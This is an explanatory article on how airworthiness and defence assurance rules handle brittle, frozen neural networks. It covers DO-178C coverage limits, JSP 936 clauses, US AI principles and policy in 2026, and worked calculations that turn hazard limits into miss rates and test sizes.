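# Reliability and brittleness of machine-learning systems in safety and airworthiness certification

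## What reliability, brittleness and airworthiness mean

Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft, including its equipment and software, for safe flight. Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, a public authority has to find it airworthy. In the United States this is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in the European Union it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Armed forces have their own authorities. The manufacturer supplies the evidence, which for software mostly concerns what the program is meant to do and how people checked that it does that and nothing more.

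In machine learning, engineers instead pick a mathematical structure, usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm then uses a large set of examples to adjust the weights until the network's outputs come close to the right answers. These networks can do jobs that are very hard to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera picture. Developers have proposed them for collision avoidance, taxiing and fault diagnosis. But they contain no written logic for an inspector to follow, and they sometimes fail abruptly on inputs that differ only slightly from the training examples.

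### Reliability, robustness and brittleness

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. It can't be quantified unless both the time and the conditions are specified. Policies on responsible AI use the word more broadly, usually to include robustness and security.

A camera model that locates the runway during a landing approach might be trained on thousands of approaches, many of them in haze but very few with the sun low behind the runway. It might then work in haze but mistake a band of glare from a low sun for the runway edge. Robustness is the ability to respond acceptably to disturbed, unusual or out-of-domain inputs, so this model is robust to haze but not to low sun. It is also brittle, because it performs well within certain conditions but fails sharply when they change, as they may within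 fifteen minutes at sunset.

The model's reliability depends on where and when the aircraft flies. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model fails on 1 approach in 1,000 in ordinary light and on 1 in 5 with a low sun. If 1% of approaches have a low sun, the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.2, or about 0.3%. If the aircraft moves to an evening schedule into a west-facing runway, where 30% of approaches have a low sun, the failure rate rises to about 6%, even though the model is unchanged.

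Robustness can also be defined mathematically. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a study by aircraft and avionics makers together with the FAA and NASA, treats two cases. For a model f that outputs a quantity, such as a distance, robustness means that |f(x + Δ) − f(x)| ≤ δ whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, so a small change Δ in the input x moves the output only a little. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, it means that f(x + Δ) = f(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, so the category stays the same. A classifier cannot satisfy this everywhere, because a small change can flip the category of inputs near a boundary, such as the one between "runway" and "no runway". A claim of robustness therefore always concerns particular inputs and a particular ε, which the engineer has to choose from knowledge of the application. Robustness to small disturbances gives no assurance about large ones, such as a low sun that alters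 much of the picture at once.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) disputes the diagnosis of brittleness, arguing that neural networks fail too often even inside their intended conditions and that their performance tends to decline gradually outside them. The image classifiers of 2020 are outdated, but the paper's conversion from accuracy per image to failures per hour still matters. A camera model that processes ten images a second makes 36,000 judgements an hour, so to fail no more than once in 1,000 hours it would have to be right about 99.999997% of the time. This standard is harsh because a well-designed system can discard a single bad frame, though it cannot so easily discard ten minutes of glare. Average performance across many kinds of change can also decline gradually while performance under one kind drops sharply. The imaginary runway model has an average failure rate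 of 0.3% but a rate of 20% in low sun.

### Frozen and adaptive models

A frozen network is one whose weights do not change after training, so it always returns the same output for the same input. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls such models "learned" AI and contrasts them with "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service.

A frozen network's outputs are repeatable, but much writing on the subject blurs this point. The *WG-114* committee page of EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, which is misleading for a frozen network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of two helicopter makers and an avionics company, gives a better description: the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable,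 and they follow statistical patterns in the training data. The paper also warns that moving a network from the powerful computers used for training to small embedded ones can introduce subtle discrepancies. The repeatability therefore applies to the version installed in the aircraft, which is the version that needs testing.

A frozen model's failure rate comes from the mix of inputs it receives, whereas a pump or a relay wears out at a random moment. The runway model will be wrong every time it receives the same glare, on every aircraft in the fleet, and so will a second copy on a second computer. Duplicate equipment is the traditional remedy for hardware faults, and AVSI notes that duplicating software across independent hardware relied on the assumption that the software itself was good enough.

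Adaptive models keep learning in service, so the version in flight soon differs from the one the authority examined. AVSI lists four problems: the operator loses control of the configuration, new behaviour emerges without a safety assessment, pilots cannot train on a system that keeps changing, and the model may learn something false. According to the FAA, nobody can qualify each successive version of such a system, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself, perhaps under new regulations with recurrent certification. The FAA regards this as a matter for research. AVSI recommends a slower cycle in which engineers collect data in service, retrain the model on the ground, verify the new frozen version and only then install it. Certification work has therefore concentrated on frozen models.

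### How an aircraft system earns approval

Every approval starts from a certification basis, the agreed set of requirements that a particular aircraft or modification has to meet. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the core requirements are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. If a design is novel, the authority can add special conditions or use an "issue paper" to agree with the applicant on what will count as compliance. The FAA requires a new certification before an operator can add AI, such as a neural network, to an aircraft with a standard airworthiness certificate.

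The Part 25 rule that matters most here is section 25.1309, on systems and equipment. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes an accepted way to comply with it. The applicant first identifies failure conditions, which are defined effects on the aircraft and the people in or around it to which one or more failures or errors contribute, given the phase of flight and the weather. For example, a failure condition could be that the display shows a false runway position during the last 200 feet of descent and the crew do not notice. The applicant then grades each condition by severity, and the grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

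| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit, average per flight hour | Software level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
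| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ | A |

Engineers calculate the average over a whole fleet's life by dividing the number of times they predict the condition will occur on all aeroplanes of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes will fly. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from dividing an overall goal of less than one accident caused by systems in 10 million flight hours among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident.

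These numbers are guidelines that support engineering judgement, and meeting them is not sufficient by itself. Under a separate requirement, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. This is hard to show for two copies of one network, because the same input, such as an image of a sunset, could cause both to fail.

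The limits in the table are for large aeroplanes. The FAA describes a "safety continuum" that runs from scheduled passenger flights, where society expects the most safety, down to experimental aircraft and drones. On a small uncrewed aircraft, level D software may be acceptable even in a system whose failure could lead to loss of control. EASA planned to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. A target copied from one class of aircraft to another may be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

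The last column of the table gives the assurance levels. An assurance level is the rigour of development and verification that an item needs, given the severity of the failures it can contribute to. The FAA uses these levels because complex systems have too many states to test exhaustively, and some of those states cannot be listed. Engineers therefore control how they build a system so that they can find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and code.

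No one has measured whether level A software fails less than once in a billion hours, although the table could be read that way. AVSI points out that current safety assessments treat software purely qualitatively and assume that the right level of rigour keeps design errors from causing a hazard. Trained models do not fit this assumption well. When the runway model makes an error in low sun, nothing in it has broken, so the nearest category in the FAA's definitions is a development error, which assurance should have removed. Yet a trained model normally has a measured error rate above zero. Slides from the committee drafting a machine-learning standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), contain both the idea that a deployed model is software, and so either correct or incorrect, and the idea that safety in machine learning also depends on performance thresholds and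 acceptable error. Reconciling these ideas is a large part of the certification problem.

### What DO-178C requires of conventional software

DO-178C is the standard normally used to approve airborne software. Developers start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. At the higher assurance levels, they refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from directly. They also link requirements, code and tests in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any line of code to the requirement it implements.

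A rule might require a warning to sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The code has one decision with two conditions, height and gear. Testers write tests from the requirement and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercised. Statement coverage requires every statement to run, and one test (low, gear up) achieves it. Decision coverage requires the decision to be both true and false across the tests, so it takes a second test in which the warning stays silent. Modified condition/decision coverage requires showing that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes three tests: low with gear up, high with gear up, and low with gear down.

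Measuring structural coverage reveals code that the requirements-based tests don't run. Suppose a programmer left in a branch that silences the warning for demonstrations. No requirement calls for the branch, so no test runs it, and the coverage report shows a gap. The developers must then delete the branch or explain it. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) describes how, for an Airbus control system, this analysis either confirms that the requirements-based tests are adequate or shows where to refine them.

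Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, add that full testing and full coverage together do not guarantee error-free code, but do give confidence that the requirements describe what the software does and does not do. That confidence depends on being able to break the requirements into small units whose behaviour follows closely from the structure of the code.

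### Where a trained model breaks the chain

No one writes the low-level requirements of a neural network. A developer can write "locate the runway edges to within one metre", but not the steps from pixel values to an edge, which is why the developer uses a network. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that the requirements for tasks that need neural networks typically do not reduce to low-level ones. The training data take the place of low-level requirements, but AVSI judged them an inadequate substitute because a data set may be incomplete and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs the network will receive in use. In the runway example, the missing requirement about low sun is a shortage of low-sun pictures in the training data, which no requirements document would show.

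Tracing also fails for machine-learning systems. The FAA describes the links between levels of requirements as broken because the lowest level is now the learned algorithm itself, which may consist of thousands of weights performing basic arithmetic. A reviewer cannot match an individual weight to the requirement it serves.

Structural coverage fails less obviously, because the developer can achieve it with almost no effort. The code that runs a network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and apply a simple function, and it does much the same for every picture. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an experiment in which one randomly chosen input covered 100% of the code. For the runway model, a clear picture taken at noon would achieve full coverage without exposing the fault in low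 sun. The counterpart of the demonstration branch lies in the weights, so a coverage report on the code cannot reveal it.

DO-178C has a category, the parameter data item, for data that influence a program's behaviour. Dmitriev and colleagues considered using it for a network's weights but rejected it because the developer would have to verify all the behaviour that results from the data. This is practical for a small configuration table, but they judged it impossible for a large network.

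The industry has agreed on this diagnosis for some years. A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, a US-based standards body, reviewed the existing standards in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), a "statement of concerns" also cited as AIR6988 or ER-022. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, besides the trouble with requirements and tracing, the committee was concerned about whether training data would be sufficient, about unintended behaviour that conventional checks are poor at finding, and about the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs. It was also concerned about integrating a component characterised by probabilities with systems whose designers assumed definite behaviour. The committee went on to draft a new standard for machine learning.

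DO-178C can still be used at the bottom of the scale. Dmitriev and colleagues examined its objectives for level D, where a failure has at most minor effects, and concluded that a frozen network can meet all of them. In their scheme, the system engineers train the network and hand it to the software team as a finished design, with ordinary written requirements above it. The network then serves as the low-level requirements, for which level D has no objectives. The result is useful, but it depends more on the absence of those objectives than on any insight into the network. From level C upward, the objectives for low-level requirements apply, and the developer needs some other evidence of how the network will behave.

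## Turning the reliability principle into requirements

Because low-level requirements cannot be written for a trained network, assurance must depend more on the higher-level requirements. For a defence system, those start from a one-sentence policy statement that nobody can test as written.

### The American and British principles

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI on the recommendation of its advisory Defense Innovation Board. They call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "Reliable", every AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test and assure its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. The UK Ministry of Defence published its own five principles in 2022. Its reliability principle requires AI-enabled systems to be "demonstrably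 reliable, robust and secure".

A tester cannot fail a system for lacking robustness until someone has specified which inputs count, what the right response is and how often the system has to give it. The two principles also require different work. Suppose the buyer of the runway camera model defines its use as daylight approaches with the sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon. The American "reliable" principle requires the developer to show that the model works in those conditions, but not with the sun at 5 degrees. The "governable" principle partly addresses the low sun, since it calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. The British principle covers the low sun directly, because the ministry defines robustness in terms of inputs outside the intended design.

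The one advantage of the American wording is that it requires someone to write down the conditions of use, on which any failure rate depends. But a developer whose model fails in low sun can meet the requirement by excluding low sun from the defined use. This is legitimate only if the aircraft really does stay out of low sun.

### What JSP 936 asks for

Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), turns the British principle into numbered clauses, in which "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice that teams apply as far as possible. Even the compulsory requirements allow some flexibility. The cover note describes the publication as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams that cannot yet comply are asked to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Where the nature of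 AI makes a requirement impossible to meet, teams can tailor it, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. Anyone judging a claim of compliance should therefore also ask for the record of tailoring.

Paragraph 73 defines "reliable" as behaviour that meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria, even if individual outputs are not entirely predictable. It also defines "robust" as the ability to handle inputs outside the AI's intended design and respond appropriately, though the ministry concedes that nobody is likely to identify all such inputs. "Secure" covers accidental loss of data, hostile action and the effects of connecting AI to other systems. The ministry adds resilience (recovery from failure) and maintainability, which the 2022 principle left out.

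Under these definitions, reliability covers how the runway model handles haze that the designers planned for, and robustness covers how it handles a low sun that they excluded. An appropriate response need not be a correct answer, so the model could count as robust if it removed the runway outline from the display and alerted the crew.

Paragraph 74 adds that nobody can expect AI to be reliable outside its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is designed to work, or guarantee that it will be error-free within them. The ministry therefore accepts some error and asks for a target.

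Paragraphs 75 to 82 are mostly compulsory. Teams must:

- define the operating context and explain it to operators and risk owners;
- constrain the system's behaviour by place, time or function, so that they can quantify the risk better;
- set performance targets for that context, and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure;
- define and demonstrate the response to inputs that they can reasonably expect from outside the design;
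- analyse security threats and failure modes, and report to the risk owner whatever the design cannot remove.

If AI replaces or assists a person or an older system, the team must also consider whether the existing performance target is still acceptable. If it is, the ministry allows the team to argue that the new arrangement is "globally at least equivalent". This argument needs care when the model is brittle. For example, a runway model could make fewer errors than pilots over a year but still introduce a new danger on clear evenings, when pilots rarely make mistakes.

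In paragraphs 138 to 148, the ministry acknowledges that in machine learning the chain of requirements often breaks at the low-level requirements. As a substitute, the team must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the high-level requirement. The high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data are distributed. A shortage of low-sun pictures is then a visible departure from a written requirement. Teams must also analyse the hazards that AI introduces and report any new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.

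The clauses on data and testing, up to paragraph 173, require three separate datasets. Developers train the model on the first and use the second to judge when it has learned enough, and a separate team uses the third to verify the result. Verification must cover the whole ODD, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases, and must show that the model behaves safely on inputs from outside the ODD. After every update, the team must test old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make the model fail at something it used to do well.

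Several of the clauses needed to judge whether this testing was thorough are only recommendations. Paragraph 173 recommends but does not require evidence that verification was sufficient, such as a measure of how much of the ODD the tests covered. Paragraph 160 only recommends collecting verification data from beyond the boundary, although teams need such data to meet paragraph 171, which is compulsory. Paragraph 140 only recommends stating performance requirements clearly, although paragraph 76 requires teams to define performance targets. If a contract copied only the compulsory clauses, the supplier would have to demonstrate performance across the domain but would not have to justify that the demonstration was sufficient. A buyer can fix this by making paragraphs 140, 160 and 173 compulsory in the contract.

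### From clause to evidence

The table below applies real clauses from JSP 936 to the imaginary runway model. The requirements and figures only illustrate the detail a tester needs, and a real target would come from a safety assessment.

| Clause | Testable requirement | Evidence | Who accepts the risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 (must): define the context and limit behaviour | The display shows a runway outline only in daylight with the sun at least 10° above the horizon | Written ODD; tests of the cut-off, which uses clock and position | Risk owner, after telling the operators |
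| 76 (must): set and demonstrate targets | Edge error is below 1 metre on 99.9% of approaches, shown with 95% confidence | Results on approaches that the training team never saw | Risk owner, who judges whether the confidence matches the danger |
| 78, 171 (must): respond safely outside the design | When glare from standing water hides an edge, the outline disappears within 1 second on 99% of test approaches | Flight recordings and checked simulations from beyond the boundary | Risk owner |
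| 82 (must): analyse failure modes | A frozen camera image triggers an alert within 2 seconds | Failure analysis; tests with deliberate faults | Risk owner, who receives a list of the failures that remain |
| 141, 142 (must): analyse hazards | Below 200 feet, the crew have a second source of runway position | Hazard analysis; new requirement on the cockpit | Risk owner for the whole aircraft system |
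| 145 (must): describe the data | At least 5% of training and test approaches have the sun between 10° and 15° | Counts by sun height, compared with the planned flying | Risk owner |
| 172 (must): retest after an update | The new version is no worse than the old in any listed combination of light and weather | Old tests repeated, with new cases added | Risk owner |
| 173 (should): argue that testing was sufficient | Tests include every listed combination of light, weather and runway surface | Coverage report that explains each gap | Risk owner |
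| 102, 166 (must): hand over or reuse the model | A list of assumptions and known weaknesses travels with the model | Model documentation, checked against test results | Risk owner before reuse; on transfer, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer |
| 88 (must): rate the risk of the whole use | Residual ethical risk is "moderate" or lower | Risk assessment that counts only working controls | The organisation itself; a defence-level committee if "major"; a top official or minister if "severe" or "critical" |

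The risk owner appears in almost every row because paragraph 6 requires that person to judge, throughout the life of the AI, whether the evidence is adequate. JSP 936 assigns no rank to the role and leaves risk management to a separate publication. The Responsible AI Senior Officer oversees a whole organisation's use of AI, and every component of the ministry had nominated one by October 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

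The ratings in the last row concern ethical risk, so an approval at that level does not replace airworthiness approval, which the military regulators cover in their own notices. The ministry also limits how much missing evidence a risk owner may accept. Paragraph 206 forbids the use of AI where imprecise requirements, lost traceability or unpredictable behaviour leave too much risk.

### Brittleness and the choice of words

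JSP 936, the British policy, requires robustness, the opposite of brittleness, but does not contain the word "brittle". The text of the five American principles contains neither "robustness" nor "brittle".

This matters less in the British case because several clauses, most clearly paragraph 36, describe brittleness without naming it. When the ministry buys a robot or autonomous system designed for civilian use, the team must identify how military conditions differ from the original ODD and test the AI to understand any "drop-offs in performance". This clause would catch, for example, a civilian survey drone that loses its way over smoke or camouflage netting.

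Emelia Probasco argued for more precise American terms in a 2022 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper compares the department's principles with a draft framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory. NIST took its definition of reliability from an international standard, which uses the word in its engineering sense. The department's "Reliable" instead combines safety, security and effectiveness. Engineers have to verify each separately, by different methods, so Probasco argues that a single word for all three will confuse them when they write contracts or weigh one property against another. Probasco would keep "responsible" and "traceable", which reflect military command and training, and would replace or supplement the other three terms with NIST's.

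Probasco would add robustness as one of the terms. Probasco calls AI systems "brittle" and notes that an enemy will look for inputs that break them. The paper cites Lohn for this, although Lohn concluded that failures inside the intended conditions are the bigger problem. Probasco's argument holds on either view, because an accuracy requirement covers failures inside those conditions and a robustness requirement covers those outside them.

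NIST's draft defined robustness as maintaining the level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A runway model that withdraws its outline in glare has failed by that definition, but may have behaved correctly under JSP 936. A specification therefore has to state whether the model should keep giving an outline in such conditions or withdraw it.

Probasco also explains reliability as consistency over time, using the example of a missile-carrier detector that must not slip from 99.99% correct to 98%. In a frozen network, such a slip would come from changed inputs, such as new terrain or a dirty lens, so the requirement has to specify the mix of conditions as well as the time interval. The American principle, which requires explicit uses and testing throughout a system's life, remains useful as an instruction to specify both, but NIST's definitions are better suited to the requirements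 themselves.

### The Army's proposal to use materiel release

Even when the terms are precise, someone still has to document the evidence. The US Army may already have many of the necessary documents. Before soldiers receive new equipment, the Army certifies, through a process called materiel release, that it is safe, suitable and supportable. *Application of Traditional Materiel Release Process to DoD Ethical Principles of AI* (2023), from the Army's DEVCOM Armaments Center, proposes treating this process as an assurance case for the principles. An assurance case is an organised argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property.

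For "Reliable", the engineers matched each part of the principle to the existing paperwork:

- Reliability, in the engineering sense, appears in the operational testers' evaluation reports and in a statement on quality, reliability, availability and maintainability.
- Safety appears in the safety certification, the system safety risk assessment and the independent safety confirmation. For aircraft, the wider set of release documents includes an airworthiness release.
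- Security falls under the cybersecurity evidence that materiel release already demands.
- Effectiveness appears in the operational testers' reports.

The process also gives force to "explicit, well-defined uses", because a use outside the intended one would be grounds for a new evaluation.

The proposal is persuasive about who should collect the evidence, but less persuasive that the evidence would expose a brittle model. A frozen network's stated reliability figure holds only if the trials contained the same mix of conditions as later use. The Armaments Center was aware of such problems. It identified data quality as a gap, listed the need for new ways to test AI and certify training data, and drew up a plan with more than 100 initiatives. It also treated robustness as separate from reliability.

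Two contractors had begun six-month studies of how to measure the quality of models and data. The proposed measures included the completeness and accuracy of the data, the balance between categories, and a "safety score" that gives different weights to a classifier's different kinds of error. For the runway model, reporting a runway that isn't there might count for more than missing a real one. Such a score makes the priorities explicit, but it doesn't account for cases missing from the test data.

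The process has since changed. *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* (McCallum, 2026) describes a new policy that followed a six-month pilot with 26 programmes. Teams now start from a library of requirements and add only those relevant to their equipment, rather than starting from a long checklist and arguing for removing items. The power to approve a release has moved to portfolio acquisition executives, the officials responsible for delivering the equipment.

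McCallum, who leads the Army's work on materiel release, argues that this gives authority to those who are accountable and removes duplicated paperwork without lowering safety standards. The article reports faster decisions, including more than eight months saved on a family of drones, but does not compare how well the equipment then performed.

The new policy weakens the 2023 proposal in its original form, because a programme no longer has to produce all the documents the mapping relied on. But each programme now agrees with its safety, test and support specialists at the outset on what evidence a release will need. They could include data quality and tests beyond the ODD in that agreement, although no fixed checklist requires this.

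### The January 2026 strategy

The same preference for speed now governs all American defence AI. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set out a new AI strategy in a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth dated 9 January. Hegseth argues that military AI is a race in which the side that learns faster wins, so moving too slowly is riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. Because commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version gives up capability, he wants the latest ones in service within 30 days of public release. Units would test AI in the field, report problems within days and receive corrections faster than an enemy could adapt.

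The strategy treats testing mainly as something to speed up. Hegseth orders the department to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself one of the obstacles, though the order could also mean removing obstacles to testing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement. The strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and effect on missions, but not of failure rates or performance in unfamiliar conditions.

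The strategy never mentions the five principles. Its passage headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" instead bars models with ideological "tuning", calls for models free of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, and orders officials to bring existing AI policy into line with the memorandum. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) criticised the absence of the principles and counted "responsible AI" among the blockers that the strategy would remove. The second criticism is overstated, because the memorandum's list of blockers does not include responsible AI.

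Other critics dispute that testing slows a force down. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI, because testing is how operators learn what a system can and cannot do. Senator Ruben Gallego, in a June letter to Hegseth, warned of risks to American and allied personnel if new rules compressed testing (Gallego, 2026).

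Each side is right about a different kind of failure. Field trials quickly find faults that occur every few hours, and they can reveal conditions that no developer thought of, but they are poor at finding rare faults. If a cockpit display misleads its crew once in 100,000 flight hours, a 1,000-hour trial has about a 99% chance of missing the fault. The 30-day rule applies to commercial models, which are very different from a frozen network in an aircraft display. The waiver board has broader powers, which could extend to a test requirement based only on the department's own policy.

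### Whether the 2020 principles remain in force

The evidence indicates that the principles still apply. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, published a review titled *Artificial Intelligence*. The review describes responsible AI, in the present tense, as the department's way of implementing the principles. It traces them from the 2020 memorandum through a reaffirmation in 2021 to the January 2026 strategy, and records no withdrawal. The strategy's order to align existing policy could still lead to changes. Perhaps for that reason, a US Senate bill defines the principles as they stood on 1 January 2025.

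The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires the use of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the principles. The department's summary of the directive also lists demonstrated reliability "under realistic conditions", which is closer to a test for brittleness than anything in the principles.

That backing may change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that, according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The update was still pending when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* appeared in July. But the memorandum also contains an explicit demand for robustness, which the Pentagon's own principles still lack. *Trump Issues AI National Security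 Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists "assurance" as one of the memorandum's four pillars, under which AI systems are to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

The principles are in force but have not been fully implemented. The 2021 memorandum set out six tenets for putting them into practice, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts. According to Military Times, 29 of these were incomplete as of April 2026, and the office responsible had filled 3 of its 10 posts in February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

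GAO also surveyed officials on 10 of the department's AI projects, out of 378 uses reported in February. Most had taken at least initial steps towards the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. But four of the 10 officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample is too small to give a rate for the whole department, but it shows that a principle can be in force for six years without being written into a project's requirements, which a supplier has to meet and a tester can check.

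## Setting a performance target and working out how much testing it needs

A tester can only check a requirement that contains a number. In aviation the number comes from a hazard analysis, in which engineers work out how each function of the aircraft could fail and grade the effects by severity.

### From a hazard to a miss rate

Take an invented camera system that alerts the pilot to aircraft on a conflicting course. It could shut down and warn the crew, raise a false alert, or miss a conflicting aircraft without any sign of trouble. Suppose the safety team classes an unannounced missed alert as major, which on a large aeroplane means no more than 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Suppose also that a conflict arises once per 100 hours. Then

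10⁻⁵ misses per hour ÷ 10⁻² conflicts per hour = 10⁻³ misses per conflict,

so the system may miss at most 1 conflict in 1,000.

The acceptable miss rate depends heavily on both the conflict rate and the severity class. Near a busy training airfield with a conflict every 10 hours, the same hourly limit would allow only 1 miss in 10,000 conflicts. The severity class matters even more. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) analysed a real design of this kind for EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean. For a version that advises a pilot, it rated an unannounced loss of the function as major if no other aircraft is a threat at the time, but as hazardous if one is. A missed alert always happens with a threat present, so hazardous is the closer match and major is a lenient choice. With a conflict every 100 hours, a hazardous rating would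 tighten the limit to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 1 miss in 100,000 conflicts. For an aircraft that flies itself, the report rated the same failure as catastrophic, which would allow 1 miss in 10 million.

The limit also has to cover everything else that could lose an alert, such as the lens, the computer and the display. Engineers divide it using a fault tree, a diagram that runs down from the unwanted event to the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several rare failures could cause the event, their probabilities add. If the safety team reserves half of the 10⁻⁵ limit for hardware, the camera model may miss only 1 conflict in 2,000. If several independent failures must coincide to cause the event, their probabilities multiply. Two independent detectors that each missed 1 conflict in 32 would both miss about 1 in 1,000. Two cameras facing the same haze would both miss conflicts much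 more often, because the haze can affect both at once. For simplicity, the example gives the camera model the whole limit.

### From flight hours to single images

Developers usually measure a camera model's accuracy per image rather than its missed alerts per hour. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, showed how to convert one to the other for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Conventional fault trees assign failure probabilities only to hardware, but Pai also included the network's errors, because a frozen network has a long-run failure rate too.

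The safety assessment allowed a failure rate of 10⁻³ per flight hour for the alert as a whole. After dividing that among the possible causes and allowing for an average of two signs per flight, it left a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation for signs that the network misses. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network judges 12 images, and simple software confirms the sign if at least 6 of them are detections. Seven misses therefore lose the sign. If the network misses each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, then

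P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. Setting this equal to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives p ≈ 0.124, and Pai rounded the requirement down to 0.1 for some margin. At 0.1 the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a network that misses 1 image in 10 could serve a system that misses only 1 sign in 20,000.

This affects how to interpret Lohn's comparison, which counted every wrong image as a failure. The best image classifiers of 2020 were wrong on more than 1 image in 100, and so fell orders of magnitude short of even the least strict hourly standard. A much better model, wrong on 1 image in 10,000, would still make 3.6 errors an hour at ten images a second. A confirmation rule like Pai's removes isolated errors, but the danger remains that several errors will occur in a row while another aircraft is approaching.

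Runs of misses are likely because 12 pictures of one sign taken within a few seconds are nearly identical. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 or misses it in all 12. It would then meet the requirement of 0.1 per image but miss 1 sign in 10, 500 times the limit. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated flaws, which disappear when a few pixels change in the next frame, from weaknesses across a region of inputs with little training data, which produce sequences of errors.

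Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them. Pai reasons that random behaviour lies between a perfect network and one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from it meet the safety objective by construction. The extreme case shows that this argument does not justify the per-image figure. The protection comes instead from a separate requirement in the same paper, on the probability of missing a sign per taxi operation, which testers have to check with realistic sequences of images. The method also leaves out false alarms, which Pai concedes makes the requirements too optimistic.

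The unit to count for the traffic detector is therefore the encounter. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends a failure rate over time for a system that continuously controls something dangerous, and a probability of failure on demand for a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong. The detector needs both measures, with missed alerts counted per conflict and false alerts per hour.

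### How many encounters a test needs

Suppose the detector misses each conflict with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a detector at the limit of acceptability to have no more than a 5% chance of passing, so

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001, this is 2.9957 / 0.0010005, or 2,995 encounters after rounding up. For small p, the answer is close to 3/p.

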